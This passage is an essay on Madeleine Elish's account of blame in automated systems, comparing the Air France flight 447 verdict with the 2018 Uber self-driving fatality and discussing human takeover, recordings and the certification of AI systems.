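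But Elish was writing about public perceptions, particularly in the United States, and explicitly left legal liability aside. The history of the case supports much of her description. Both companies blamed pilot error throughout, and a court convicted them only after 17 years, a dismissal and an acquittal. Lamy's description of the pilots as "rehabilitated" implies that people had been blaming them. The delay also fits the comparison with the Therac-25, since the judges had far more information than the reporters of 2012.

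The court went further than Elish in one respect, by calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Elish accepts that operators' mistakes contribute to accidents, and says that operators' actions undoubtedly made the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant worse. She objects to treating those actions in isolation. If the court's phrase describes causes, it seems to oversimplify in the opposite direction. It is easier to defend as a statement about who is legally responsible for the deaths.

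### From pilots to people supervising AI

In *The limits of almost totally safe systems*, Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) use flight 447 to raise a more general worry that advances in technology tempt people to build systems their operators cannot fully understand. Elish applies the case directly to AI. MIT Technology Review, discussing her work, distinguishes between who deserves the blame when an algorithm causes harm and who actually gets it.

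Both discuss the self-driving Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges.

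The legal outcome came after Elish's article and was nearly the reverse of the Paris ruling. In 2019 prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A court can therefore blame the nearest operator even when investigators have documented failures in the software.

The comparison with pilots is strongest for the takeover. Elish writes that people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last minute, and that their awareness tends to fall as automation does more. A safety driver, like a pilot in cruise, watches a system that rarely needs help and may have only seconds to respond when it does. Operators may also have too little information about the system's state. At Three Mile Island, no gauge directly showed the level of cooling water in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from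 another tank and got it wrong. Elish therefore doubts that a "human in the loop" can always make up for a machine's mistakes.

Google's self-driving programme also concluded that it could not reasonably solve the problem of having a car drive itself until something difficult happened and then hand over to a person. Tesla kept drivers involved. In 2015 it proposed that they approve automatic lane changes with the turn signal, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted that they could not give up responsibility. In Elish's view, this arrangement makes the driver both superfluous and essential.

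The comparison with AI is weaker for assigning responsibility after an accident. Pilots hold licences and must pass regular checks, so the Paris court could cite the specific checks and refresher flights that Swiftair's crew had missed. Air France also had an incident-reporting system, whose reports showed what the airline knew before the crash. Elish wrote in 2019 that the laws and norms for autonomous systems were still forming. She worried that ordinary users who blamed themselves for an accident might not use their legal rights.

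Recordings also affect who is held responsible, though they don't always protect the operator. Flight 447's recorders let investigators compare what the pilots did with what their displays showed. The Uber car had a camera facing the driver, and the police released footage of her looking down just before the impact. News coverage soon focused on her, and a preliminary report describing the software failures came out two months later.

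Certification is another difference. Engineers can test an autopilot against a defined set of conditions, but Elish asks how anyone could certify a deep-learning system that has no such set. She suggests that certification should cover how people and machines work together, not only whether each part works. Aviation has only partly reached that point. The proposed rule on low-energy alerts, which covers the crew's response as well as the equipment, is still not in force.
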